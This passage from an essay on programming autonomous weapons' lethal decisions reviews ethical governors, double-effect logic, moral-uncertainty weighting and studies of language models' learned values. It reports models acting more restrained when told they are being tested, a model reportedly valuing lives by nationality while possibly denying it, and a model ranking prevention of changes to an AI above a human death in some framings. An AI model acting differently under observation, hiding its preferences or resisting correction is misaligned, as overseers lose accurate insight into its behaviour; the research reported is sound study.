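The governor checks a shot beforehand. A companion program, the ethical adaptor, responds to the results. It keeps a number called guilt, though Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing. Guilt rises after an attack if the actual damage exceeds the robot's prediction by more than a set margin. Criticism from a human operator also raises it.

The increase in guilt depends on how many civilians and friendly soldiers died, and on how far the deaths and damage exceeded what the target's importance allowed. The designers give each of these a weight. The program then multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1, which is lower for more important missions. Two unexpected civilian deaths therefore add less guilt on an important mission than on a minor one, even though the harm to the victims is the same.

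Guilt cannot fall during a mission, so the adaptor can only tighten the constraints. Each class of weapon switches off when guilt passes its limit, and the most destructive class has the lowest limit. When guilt reaches the maximum, the robot can still do reconnaissance but cannot fire until people have reviewed what happened. Only an operator who takes explicit responsibility can override this.

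In the team's demonstration, a simulated uncrewed helicopter patrolled between two attack zones with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties. Ground forces then found two dead civilians, and the blast had badly damaged a nearby building. Such a result raises guilt, and once guilt passes the limit for bombs, the helicopter can use only its missiles and gun. The weights and limits in the test were arbitrary because the team only wanted to show that the mechanism could work.

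The adaptor would be quite useful at the runway, because it can detect a badly chosen firing threshold. Suppose it disables the sentry's gun after three harmless children have died. If the sentry fires whenever one sensor raises an alarm, about 84% of the children it shoots are harmless, and the gun switches off after 3.6 shots on average. If it waits for two sensors to agree, it fires about 14 times before the gun switches off. With three sensors, it fires about 210 times. The army would not need to know the base rate, but somebody would have to examine the tube after each shot.

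However, the adaptor doesn't correct a sentry that is too cautious. It assesses only what happens after the robot fires, so it adds no guilt when a crew dies because the sentry held fire. Even if it did, more guilt could only disable the gun.

Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the architecture. In a 2017 paper published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin wrote that use of such technology in battle was probably "a decade or two away". By then his laboratory had adapted the governor for health care. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so their carers misread them. The medical version uses a small humanoid robot that watches for signs such as raised voices and steps in when the relationship between patient and carer deteriorates.

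### Double effect as a proof

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote the doctrine in a formal logic with symbols for what an agent knows, intends and ought to do. Like the program of Bonnemains and colleagues, their software rejects forbidden actions and actions that use harm as a means to a good effect. It also requires that the good exceed the harm by more than a set margin, and that the agent intend at least one good effect and no bad ones.

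Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also list the condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all. They left it out of the program because it requires reasoning about situations that did not occur, which is much harder to automate.

The program tests whether a harm is a means or a side effect by removing the people or things involved in the harm from its description of the situation. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means; otherwise, it was a side effect.

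They tested the program on two versions of the trolley problem with two people on the main track. Each death counted as −1 and the required margin was 0.5, so killing one person to save two did enough good to meet it. In the first version, the trolley can be switched to a side track where one person stands. The program allowed the switch because the two would be saved even if the side track were empty. In the second, someone has to push a person in front of the trolley to stop it. The program did not allow the push because the trolley would hit the two if that person weren't there. Each version took less than three seconds.

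In 2021 Bringsjord and colleagues applied the method to guns. In one simulation, a gunman is about to attack innocent people, and the program proves in under a second that it must lock the weapon. In the other, police officers want to shoot an attacker to save four of their own, and the program takes three seconds to prove that it must leave their guns unlocked.

The removal test counts the attacker's death as a side effect, because the officers would be perfectly safe if the attacker were removed from the situation, though killing the attacker might seem to be a means of saving them. The child's death at the runway is also a side effect under this test, because the crew would land safely if the child had never been there. Bonnemains and colleagues' program treats the child's death as a means and forbids the shot. The two programs both apply the doctrine of double effect but produce different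 results in the central case, because their designers defined "means" differently.

The removal test has some philosophical support, since it matches the argument that killing McMahan's falling man differs from using a bystander as a shield. But it doesn't protect the harmless child with the drainpipe either, because the child isn't a means to anything. The program can spare the child only if the action is forbidden or the good is too small.

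Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program could not handle uncertainty, but a programmer could replace the certain deaths with expected ones. At a *p* of 0.16 and with 20 aboard, firing saves a net 0.45 lives, just under the margin of 0.5, so the sentry holds fire. With 21 aboard, it saves 0.52 and the sentry shoots. Unless the designers have put shooting children on the forbidden list, the program behaves like the utilitarian formula with a small safety margin. *Strength Factors* (2017) adds a system for uncertainty to the same family of logics. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sketches an algorithm to help automate the proofs.

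The design's most distinctive condition concerns intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car satisfies the doctrine, so a checker needs access to a machine's intentions as well as its actions. They say that a system cannot be verified if it turns sensor data into actions without revealing its intentions. Someone could ask such a system what it intends, but would have to trust the answer.

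In the trolley simulations, the programmers entered an obligation to save the two people, and the software derived the intention from that obligation. A sentry built this way would intend to protect the crew because its programmers had entered an obligation to do so. Checking the condition on intention would therefore reveal little about the sentry, though it might detect that a programmer had entered "kill children" as a goal.

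Speed is another problem. Three seconds on a laptop is already most of the time the sentry has, and no method can guarantee an answer to every question in a logic this expressive. In the gun simulation, the gun stays locked if the program fails to prove that an exception applies. A sentry with the same default would hold fire whenever its proof took too long.

### Weights from information theory

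All the designs so far need people to supply the values. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, want to reduce that work. They expect commanders to use AI to simulate far more situations than people could judge one by one. People would choose and scale the ethical measures beforehand, the computer would calculate how much each measure counts, and people would then pick the final course of action. They add that an autonomous system could use the same method to decide whether to fire at a target.

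Their example is an autonomous weapon that meets an enemy armoured formation. The example uses two measures: force protection, which represents the military advantage of attacking, and proportionality, which represents how ethically acceptable the attack is. Scenario 1 emphasises force protection more, and Scenario 2 is more ethically complicated. The team drew 300 values for each measure in each scenario from a distribution, which they used in place of a full simulation.

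| | Force protection, average (variance) | Proportionality, average (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

The program multiplies each measure's average by its weight, adds the results, and recommends using the weapon in the scenario with the higher score. Scenario 1 scores higher if the weight of force protection is above 0.46, and Scenario 2 does if it is below.

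The weights come from the variances. Scenario 1 accounts for 74% of the total variance in force protection and 20% in proportionality. Akay and colleagues put these shares into three formulas.

| Weights based on | Force protection | Proportionality | Score, Scenario 1 | Score, Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each measure | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
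| Comparison with the other measure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Including the expert's expectations reverses the ranking, and Akay and colleagues rightly conclude that human judgement is important. The formulas also have more basic problems.

Entropy here measures how evenly the variance is split between the scenarios. Akay and colleagues argue that a measure deserves less weight if its variance is similar for every course of action, but their formula gives such a measure more weight. Force protection has the more even split, so it gets a weight of 0.54. If they had weighted each measure by how far its entropy falls below the maximum, as their argument suggests, force protection would have received 0.38 and Scenario 2 would have come first.

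The expert formula gives a measure more weight the further the simulation result is from the expert's prediction. The expert had predicted a 10% share for Scenario 1 on proportionality, and the simulation gave 20%. If the expert had correctly predicted 20%, proportionality would have had a weight of zero, and Scenario 1 would have won by 15 to 8. The expert never says how much proportionality matters compared with force protection. The remaining formula compares the measures with each other, and when there are only two, it gives each a weight of 0.50 whatever the simulation results are.

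Even with better formulas, a statistical weight seems unlikely to work as a moral one, because a death is no less important when it is predictable. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties stay high in every scenario, their variance is low and they should count for less. In the aircrew case, the child dies every time the sentry fires and never when it holds fire, so neither option has any variance. By this reasoning, the child's death should have no weight (though the formula itself would divide zero by zero), and the sentry would fire whenever that made the crew even slightly safer.

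Akay and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that statistical importance differs from subjective importance, and assume that a decision maker has already approved the scale of each measure so that it reflects its moral importance. In that case, the program should simply add the approved values. Multiplying one value by 0.07 and the other by 0.93 undoes the scaling that the decision maker approved. Variance could still help testers decide which measures need more simulation runs.

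### What people set and what happens in a tie

| Design | What people set | What the program computes | What happens in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnemains and colleagues | Facts, preferences and the label on each decision | A verdict from each theory | "Undetermined" from the utilitarian test |
| Governor of Arkin and colleagues | Prohibitions, obligations, required certainty and permitted damage | Whether the attack is allowed, and with what weapon and release point | It keeps the first of two equally harmful release points |
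| Double-effect logic of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Forbidden acts, values, margin and obligations | A proof that the action is allowed | No permission if good and harm are equal |
| Akay and colleagues | Measures, their scales and sometimes an expert's expectations | Weights and a ranking | The commander makes the final choice |

In the earlier tie, with a crew of 8 and a *p* of 1/3.6, the governor would hold fire because the certainty is too low, and the double-effect program would hold fire because there is no net benefit. An "undetermined" verdict has the same result in practice, since the gun does not fire without an order. At the runway, such a design always leaves the risk with the crew, although a programmer might think it neutral in hard cases.

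Another approach is to design the program so that it always chooses an action. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system they helped develop for uncrewed aircraft. A planner labels each possible plan with the ethical principles it would break, and ETHAN ranks the plans by how serious those violations are. Its developers used a mathematical method called model checking to confirm that ETHAN breaks a principle only when every other available plan is worse. It would therefore choose an action even when the double-effect test rejects every option, although people still have to decide how serious each violation is.

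### Newer designs

The governor's basic design, in which a separate program checks the main program's proposed actions, is still in use. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies it to autonomous systems in general. Developers collect social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules and write them as a formal model. Enforcement software runs the model alongside the system and brings the system's behaviour back within the rules. At the runway, such a program might go beyond blocking a forbidden shot and order the warning instead.

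*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal architecture for autonomous systems and discusses an additional problem in defence, where a system may have to act without radio contact and faster than a commander can intervene. The sentry is in this position during a landing, so any check on it has to run on the machine itself.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers built-in limits for a different purpose, convincing other countries that a weapon cannot start a war. It discusses "active shields", weapons that check for certain conditions before they work, and cites the ethical governor as a related idea. It warns that the owner might trick the shield into falsely detecting an attack. The sentry's governor has the same weakness. An officer who wanted it to fire could raise *p* above the required certainty by entering a higher base rate for hostile children, without changing any prohibition.

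## Why the choice is hard to encode

Better code would fix some of these programs' failures, such as the missing rule for empty lists, but even an excellent programmer would face other difficulties.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Suppose the sentry's rule is to fire on anyone near the runway who has a missile on their shoulder while an aircraft is landing. A child finds a missile that fighters left behind and carries it to the airfield to hand it in, resting it on one shoulder because it is heavy. An aircraft is landing, so the child fits the rule and the sentry fires. The programmer could add an exception for people walking towards the gate, but attackers would then take that route to avoid being shot.

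Bellaby thinks programmers can never fully encode this choice. If they write all the rules beforehand, they have to anticipate every type of situation the weapon might face and the correct response to each, and people are too unpredictable for that. The usual alternative is machine learning, in which engineers supply example situations with correct responses and the software extrapolates to new ones. But extrapolation is a best guess, and Bellaby points out that it becomes less reliable the further a case is from the examples. For instance, a sentry's training examples might include children who attack and children who play with pipes, but not a child returning a missile.

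A good reply is that a weapon needs rules only for the place where it will be used. Phalanx's simple criteria are usually enough at sea. An army could simplify the sentry's surroundings too, by fencing off the approach to the runway, moving civilians out and switching the sentry on only during landings.

Confining the weapon works well for ships but less well for an airfield beside a village. Children get through fences, and shelling can knock a fence down overnight. The sentry would then be applying rules written for different conditions, so someone has to keep checking that the programmer's assumptions still hold. Confinement also gives up much of what armies hope to gain. Bellaby describes plans for systems that would decide for themselves when to start a mission and whom to target, and confining them to a fenced area would not make those decisions simple.

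The programmer can also tell the sentry to hold fire whenever it doesn't recognise a situation. That would save the child with the found missile, but it would leave the crew unprotected against any attacker who tried something new.

### When the sentry cannot keep both duties

Now suppose the sentry has all the relevant information. The child is certainly about to fire, but only because armed men have threatened the child's family. Many people would say the sentry has a duty to protect the crew and a duty not to kill a blameless child, but it cannot fulfill both.

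The simplest solution is a strict priority ordering, in which a lower duty counts only when the higher one doesn't settle the matter. Such an ordering ignores how much is at stake on each side. If protecting the crew comes first, the sentry would shoot a child with a *p* of 0.001, because doing so would make the crew of 20 very slightly safer. If sparing the child comes first, the sentry would never shoot a child, however many people were aboard.

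More specific duties help. Dennis and Fisher report that ETHAN, the program for uncrewed aircraft, has separate principles against colliding with people and colliding with other aircraft, although both are about safety. The sentry's programmer could rank three outcomes from worst to least bad: killing a child who is probably harmless, exposing a crew to a likely attack, and killing a child who is almost certainly attacking. This ordering seems sensible, but the programmer would have to turn "probably" and "almost certainly" into numbers, which brings back the dispute about the firing threshold.

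Another option is a rule with exceptions, which could forbid shooting a child unless *p* is at least 0.9, the aircraft cannot climb away and at least 8 people are aboard. Each condition is reasonable on its own, but ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and nobody is likely to have thought about most of them.

W. D. Ross designed a theory for conflicts of this sort. *The Right and the Good* (1930) lists several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping people and not harming them. Ross called them prima facie duties, because each one binds us unless a stronger duty overrides it in the circumstances. An overridden duty still matters. If you break a promise to meet a friend to help an accident victim, you do the right thing, but you still owe the friend an explanation.

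At the runway, the army has promised to protect the crew and has a duty not to harm the child. Ross thought that the duty not to harm is generally stricter than the duty to help, which favours the child, but he gave no formula and left the final decision to judgment about the particular case. His account plausibly describes how thoughtful people decide, but it gives a programmer little to encode beyond an instruction to record the overridden duty so that the army can compensate the child's family.

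GenEth, another program that Dennis and Fisher describe, is designed to learn that judgment from ethicists. It scores each of two actions on every ethical feature, such as privacy or a patient's safety, and subtracts one set of scores from the other. It then uses the ethicists' verdicts on sample cases to determine which combinations of differences favour which action. For the sentry, ethicists would judge cases with different crews and evidence, and the software would infer from their verdicts when each action is preferable.

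This is probably the best available method for handling conflicting duties, because people find it easier to judge a case than to choose weights for the duties. It also allows a decision to be explained by the features that settled it. But it needs ethicists who agree, and when Statman and his colleagues surveyed experts about civilian casualties, the experts disagreed. Even for a small care robot with six possible actions, such as recharging itself or reminding a patient to take medicine, the method produced 13 regions, each covering a different combination of features. Dennis and Fisher warn that people can make mistakes both when they express their values as rules and when they turn the rules into code.

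### A choice that no program can always get right

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) construct a case in which one of two options is clearly better, but no program can reliably tell which.

One argument uses variants of the trolley problem. In the first, you shoot a villain who is about to divert a trolley towards some workers, without knowing that the switch has rusted solid and nobody is in danger. You choose wrongly because you lack a fact. In the final variant, the villain, who claims to have reformed, has written new control software for the railway and hands over all of its code. A robot must detain her if the software would ever send a train into the workers, and otherwise release her. The code determines the right answer, and the robot has unlimited time to analyse it, but no program can give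 the right answer for every piece of software she might have written.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a contrary program that takes another program's code and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. The contrary program would then run for ever if the checker predicts that the other program stops, and stop if it predicts that the other program runs for ever. When given its own code, the contrary program would do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

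Running a program may not tell us whether it will ever stop. If it stops, we have the answer, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow.

The villain can build this difficulty into the railway software. She picks any program and has the software simulate it for a limited number of steps, with longer inputs allowing more steps. If the simulated program stops within the limit, the software sends the train into the workers. The software always finishes quickly, but it has a deadly input if and only if the simulated program would eventually stop. A robot that could always identify deadly railway software could therefore solve the halting problem.

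Englert and colleagues also give a military version, in which terrorists have sabotaged the software that steers convoys of driverless vehicles. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles to inspect the code, and must use deadly force if and only if it is malicious. By the same proof, no drone can judge every possible program correctly.

The theorem shows that every checker fails on some programs, but not that those programs are common. Englert and colleagues accept that such cases may be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about whether a person could do better. The threshold formula always finishes. The sentry's difficulty is much more like the rusted switch, because the sentry lacks facts about the child.

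Even a sentry that had to analyse code could often avoid the halting problem, which arises when a question about a program has no time limit or covers infinitely many inputs. Suppose the sentry intercepted the missile's guidance software and had to predict whether sabotage would make the missile miss. It would need to determine only what the software would do with one set of inputs over the next ten seconds, and a fast enough computer could do that by running the software.

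For code inspection in general, Englert and colleagues recommend requiring the manufacturer to supply a computer-checkable proof that its software meets a specification. Checking a finished proof is easy even when no method is guaranteed to find one. An army could use such a proof to confirm that the sentry never fires below its threshold, but the proof wouldn't show that *p* was correct. Englert and colleagues also worry that a government might excuse a machine's crime as a "provably unavoidable exception". That excuse wouldn't apply if the sentry shot a child carrying a drainpipe, because the halting problem wouldn't have caused the error.

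### Dividing confidence between moral theories

A programmer may also be unsure which moral theory is right. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for treating this like uncertainty about facts. A program that did so would give each theory a probability, multiply each theory's score for an action by that probability and add the results.

Suppose the programmer has 60% confidence in act utilitarianism and 40% in the deontological theory that counts wrongfully killing a harmless child as 81 crew deaths. The aircraft has a crew of 20, and *p* is 0.16. For the utilitarian, firing is better than holding fire by 0.45 lives. For the deontologist, it is worse by about 66.5 crew deaths, because the 0.84 chance of killing a harmless child counts as 68 and the shot saves only 1.45 crew members. The combined score for firing is:

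0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 66.5 ≈ −26.3

The sentry therefore holds fire. But this calculation assumes that a crew member's death has the same value in both theories. We could instead assume that a harmless child's death has the same value in both, which means dividing the deontologist's scores by 81. Or we could give both theories equal influence by scaling each one's scores so that its best and worst options differ by 1.

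| What the two theories have in common | Utilitarian score for firing | Deontological score for firing | Combined score at 60% and 40% | Utilitarian confidence needed to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a crew member's death | +0.45 | −66.5 | −26.3 | 99.3% |
| Value of a harmless child's death | +0.45 | −0.82 | −0.06 | 65% |
| Difference between best and worst options | +1 | −1 | +0.2 | 50% |

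With the same confidence in the same theories, the sentry holds fire under two of these methods and shoots under the other. Neither theory determines which method is correct, since neither refers to the other's units.

Giving the theories an equal say can make the sentry's decision depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose we add a third option, shelling ten harmless villagers for no reason. Both theories rank it last, so it should make no difference. But it stretches the utilitarian scale by a factor of about 23 and the deontological one by only about 12, which shrinks the utilitarian case for firing more than the deontological case against it. The combined score for firing becomes slightly negative, so the sentry now spares the child.

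If one theory absolutely prohibits killing a harmless child and treats it as infinitely bad, even 1% confidence in that theory would stop the sentry from firing at a *p* of 0.999. The programmer could avoid comparing scales by always following the theory they have the most confidence in. But that ignores how much is at stake under each theory, and a change in confidence from 49% to 51% could reverse the sentry's behaviour.

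It helps to look for an option that does well under every theory being considered. If the sentry can warn the aircraft off with only 0.1 expected deaths, that option ranks above both firing and holding fire under both theories, so their scales don't matter. When no such option exists, the choice of scale is another moral decision, and the programmer should record it as one.

### Trade-offs that nobody wrote down

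A program can also trade off lives in a way that nobody chose. Suppose engineers train the sentry on records of human guards' decisions, and the guards fired to protect crews of 20 whenever *p* was above 0.05. By the threshold formula, the guards treated a child's death as 0.05 × 9, or 0.45, of a crew member's. The software would learn to copy their decisions, though nobody had written 0.45 into it or agreed to that weight. Bellaby warns that training data contain the racial and cultural biases of the community that produced them, and that a machine can make those biases look neutral and scientific.

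Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text and then from people's ratings of their answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined what trade-offs these models had learned. The researchers showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, in both orders, and asked which one each model preferred. They then fitted a numerical value to every outcome. Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

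The researchers varied the number of people saved in each country and worked out which numbers a model valued equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o treated about 10 American lives as equivalent to 1 Japanese life. The same model might deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. If a sentry used a similar ratio and the child belonged to the less favoured nationality, the firing threshold for the crew of 8 would fall from 0.28 to 0.03.

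The models had to pick one option, which is a weakness of the method. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated part of the study with an added option for indifference, and GPT-4o then rated the lives equally. This is a serious objection to the ten-to-one figure, since a forced choice can turn a slight leaning, or a habit of answering "A", into an apparent moral view. The models were also asked which state of the world is preferable, which is not quite the same as being asked whom to save.

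Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's values stay the same across different tasks. They put similar questions to five models directly and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, and saving lives still ranked above receiving money. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions, but it did so for no region when writing the news article or the Reddit post.

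If the sentry's weight for the child varied by the same factor, its threshold for the crew of 20 could be 0.11 in one context and 0.27 in another. The *p* of 0.16 lies between them, so whether the sentry shot the child could depend on the wording of its instructions.

Tests on military and life-and-death decisions show similar sensitivity. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models. Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, and civilian deaths became the largest factor for 12 models.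 The ranking changed mainly because the chance of success had less effect; the effect of civilian deaths did not reliably increase. An army that told a model it was being tested might see more restraint than it would get in the field.

The language of the prompt can also affect a model's choice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put models in charge of simulated nuclear launches. Claude Sonnet never launched when its side was already dominant and the prompt was in French or Japanese. In French it mostly reasoned that a strike would be disproportionate, while in Japanese it often mentioned the victims. By contrast, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that removing confusing features from the prompt made the answers more uniform, and all four OpenAI models then gave utilitarian answers to the trolley dilemma. A commander who installed such a model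 might therefore get a utilitarian sentry without having chosen one.

A model's knowledge of the rules of war doesn't determine how it will apply them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. One question describes a strike likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

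*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by having them recommend actions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the tests, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, did so in 31.0%. Language models marked the recommendations using checklists from three military lawyers, and three of the nine tested models were also judges. That is a reason to distrust small differences between the leading models, but it can hardly explain a gap of 61 percentage points.

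One remedy is to retrain the model on values that people have chosen. Mazeika and colleagues did this with the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the model's political bias fell, including in situations outside its training. A safer approach for the sentry is to prevent learned software from setting the moral weights. Dennis and Fisher propose a design in which separate components assess the evidence and a short set of readable rules makes the decision. A neural network could then estimate *p* while people set the threshold, and inspectors could check the two parts separately. Nobody would have to question the machine to find out what value it assigns to a child's life, though bias could still get in through *p*.

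### Who can change the program

Suppose the army solves all of these problems and sets the weight for wrongfully killing a child at 81. For a crew of 20, the sentry requires a *p* of 0.9. If an officer deletes the 8, the weight becomes 1, the required *p* falls to 0.1, and the sentry fires after a single alarm. The officer could also switch the constraint off.

Human soldiers can receive terrible orders too, but Bellaby notes that a soldier can always refuse and is expected to refuse an unjustified order. A commander who wants 100 guards to shoot children has to persuade all of them, and any of them might refuse or report the order, whereas a software update could change 100 autonomous sentries overnight.

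The settings should not be permanent, because someone would have to correct the program's base rate if hostile children near the runway proved rarer than the army had assumed. The system should allow such corrections while making improper changes difficult and visible.

Englert and colleagues suggest giving every machine a secret digital key, stored in tamper-resistant hardware, to sign each entry in its log. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signatures, so any later change to the record could be detected. An army could protect a sentry's settings similarly, by having it reject any new weight unless both a commander and a military lawyer had signed it.

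This would stop a rogue officer more easily than it would stop a government. The state that owns the sentry also controls the people who hold the keys, and it can replace the hardware. A foreign inspector with a third key could block a change, but few armies would let an outsider decide whether their weapons worked.

People can also change a program's behaviour without meaning to. Engineers often compress a language model to fit on a small computer by storing its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, its compliance with the law of war fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, although nobody had edited a rule. An army would therefore have to repeat its legal tests on the exact version it installed, and again after every update. The compressed model still took an average of 17 seconds to reach a decision, which would be too slow for the sentry.

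## What people accept from a machine, and who answers for its choice

Whoever controls the sentry's settings will have to defend them to pilots, villagers and voters who had no part in choosing them. Psychologists have asked members of the public what a machine should do when lives are at stake whichever option it chooses, and one of their experiments is quite close to the aircrew case.

### A child's life against a terrorist attack

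Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and two colleagues gave survey participants a military dilemma in *AI in the Sky* (2019). An agent can launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Some participants read about a human drone pilot, others about an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence. They judged what the agent should do and how much blame it deserved for its choice.

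Across three surveys, more than 80% of the participants who were willing to judge the agent thought it should launch the strike, whether it was a person or a machine. But participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, while the choice made less difference to how much they blamed the machines. Malle's team suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which justifies the launch and makes cancelling look like a failure of duty. Participants were less ready to see a machine as part of one.

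These results leave out many respondents, since only 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI and 51% about the drone. Someone who thinks a drone shouldn't make this decision at all can't express that by choosing between "launch" and "cancel". The child in the story is a bystander, so the results are more relevant to the child standing behind an adult attacker than to the child with the tube.

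### A robot at the switch

Malle's group had already tested a trolley problem involving a robot. A repairman, or a repair robot, is inspecting the rails in a coal mine when the brakes fail on a train carrying four miners. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless the repairman or robot diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* compares the 2015 results with the responses of 199 people to a second version. That version makes clear that the train slows because it hits the single miner, so the miner's death is the means of saving the four.

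| Version | Agent | Called diverting wrong | Called not diverting wrong | Blame for diverting (0 to 100) | Blame for not diverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death as a side effect | Repairman | 49% | 15% | 60 | 12 |
| Death as a side effect | Robot | 13% | 30% | 40 | 29 |
| Death as the means | Either | 36% | 16% | 42 | 22 |

In the first version, people wanted the robot to be more utilitarian than the man, but in the second this difference disappeared. Scheutz and Malle admit that readers could have taken the first story either way, and that the second also includes more about the four miners being saved, so they can't be sure which change in wording removed the difference. The second version is the better guide to a sentry that aims at the child, and it doesn't support the idea that the public would let a machine sacrifice people whom a soldier should spare.

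Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, returned to the mine dilemma in a survey of 1,002 American adults. For both the repairman and the robot, 71.1% thought diverting the train was permissible. When the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the robot's figure fell to 61.8%. Asked whether the engineers could permissibly program it that way, 62.9% said yes. The gap between the engineers and the repairman is at the usual limit of statistical significance, so it may be smaller than it looks. But the result makes sense, because engineers have months to think about a choice that a repairman must make in seconds. Every robot sentry has programmers, so a survey that describes it simply as "a robot" may overstate how much sacrifice people will accept from it.

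People also seem to care about who caused the danger. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 participants, replaced the choice between acting and doing nothing with a choice of whom to rescue. Participants judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident, whereas a program that only counts deaths would save the two.

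### Buyers, cadets and advice

People can approve of a machine that sacrifices one person to save many and still not want their own lives to depend on it. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and two colleagues surveyed about 1,900 Americans on driverless cars. In one of the surveys, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred not to buy such a car for themselves. Under a hypothetical law requiring cars to minimise deaths, the median participant put the likelihood of buying a driverless car at 21 out of 100, compared with 59 without the law.

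Later experiments asked participants to judge from outside the car. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants reported more guilt, shame and disgust at decisions not to sacrifice the driver to save a larger number of people. The buyer's reluctance and the onlooker's disgust are fairly consistent, since neither puts the person answering at risk.

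Armies buy the sentries, and their crews are in the same position as passengers in a self-driving car. Manufacturers will therefore be under pressure to protect the aircraft rather than the families who live beside the runway, who are not their customers.

Soldiers' own views are harder to find, and advice can change them. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) followed 62 American military cadets who spent three months of a strategy course working with either a human or a humanoid robot adviser. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. At first, 61% chose one of the three compromises in the middle. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser changed their answer, almost the same share.

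The adviser next recommended the opposite, losing more soldiers to protect civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 returned to their original answers. Every cadet received advice, so it is unclear whether some changed their answers only because they were asked repeatedly. Still, a person supervising the sentry may be a weaker check than their formal authority implies. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, a study listed by the Belgian Royal Military Academy, found that both an aggressive and a conservative AI influenced participants' hard moral choices, and that participants reported feeling less responsible while working with either one.

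### What the surveys can justify

A survey can help an army predict whom people will blame, whether crews will trust the sentry and what the army will have to explain after a shooting. A utilitarian would count these as real consequences, but public approval doesn't by itself make the shot right. Even if 80% of Americans would fire on the child at a *p* of 0.16, a deontologist would still say that a harmless child has a right not to be killed, and that a majority can't override that right.

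The survey questions also leave out the uncertainty that makes the runway case hard. If a survey did mention a 95% accurate alarm, many people would approve because they misread that figure. The samples are largely people in rich countries who answer online questionnaires, not villagers with children.

Whether a machine should make a decision is also a separate question from what it should decide. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies that found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel, and they objected even when the decisions turned out well. Someone could therefore answer in Malle's research that the drone should launch and still consistently believe that nobody should have put a drone in charge.

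### Germany's rules for cars

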